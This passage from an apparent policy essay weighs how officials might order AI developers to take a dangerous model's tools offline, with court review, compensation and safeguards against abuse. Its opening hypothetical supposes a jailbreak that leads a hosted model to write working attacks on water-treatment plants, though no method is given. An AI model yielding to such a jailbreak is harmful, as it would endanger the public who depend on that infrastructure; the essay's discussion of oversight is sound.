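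Suppose that at noon on a Monday the testing centre confirms that a jailbreak makes a hosted model write working attacks on water-treatment plants. The Secretary tells the developer, which offers to switch off the model's coding tools while it builds a filter. The centre finds that switching them off stops the attacks, so at 2 p.m. the Secretary orders only those tools offline. The developer gets the full reasons for the order on Wednesday and can put its objections to a judge by Thursday. By the following Monday the centre has tested four rival models and found the same weakness in one of them. The Secretary must restrict that model too or publish a reason for not doing so. The original order then lapses unless a judge extends it.

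The second signature might be a weak check in practice. The government's current testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, so the Secretary would be asking a subordinate to agree. The June order leaves such judgements to the National Security Agency (NSA), but Tillipman would rather have the testing office run the public standard and the NSA supply classified details of the threat. Intelligence officials know more about attackers, but outsiders find it harder to check their conclusions.

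Governments must also choose whether to compensate developers for mistaken orders. An order that stopped 10% of Anthropic's revenue for seven days would cost the company about $130 million at its autumn revenue rate. Compensation would make officials more careful and developers more willing to cooperate, but it could also make officials hesitate when a model is dangerous. A compromise would be to pay only when a judge finds that the official had no reasonable basis for the order.

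Officials could still abuse this limited power. Testers can probably find some jailbreak in almost any large model, so an official who wanted to punish a developer could often point to a real flaw, just as Vullo could point to real breaches of insurance law. Testing competitors' models would usually expose the abuse by showing that they had the same flaw. But if the developer's model was far ahead of every other, there would be nothing comparable to test, and a judge would have to look for the motive in the official's messages and the timing of the order.
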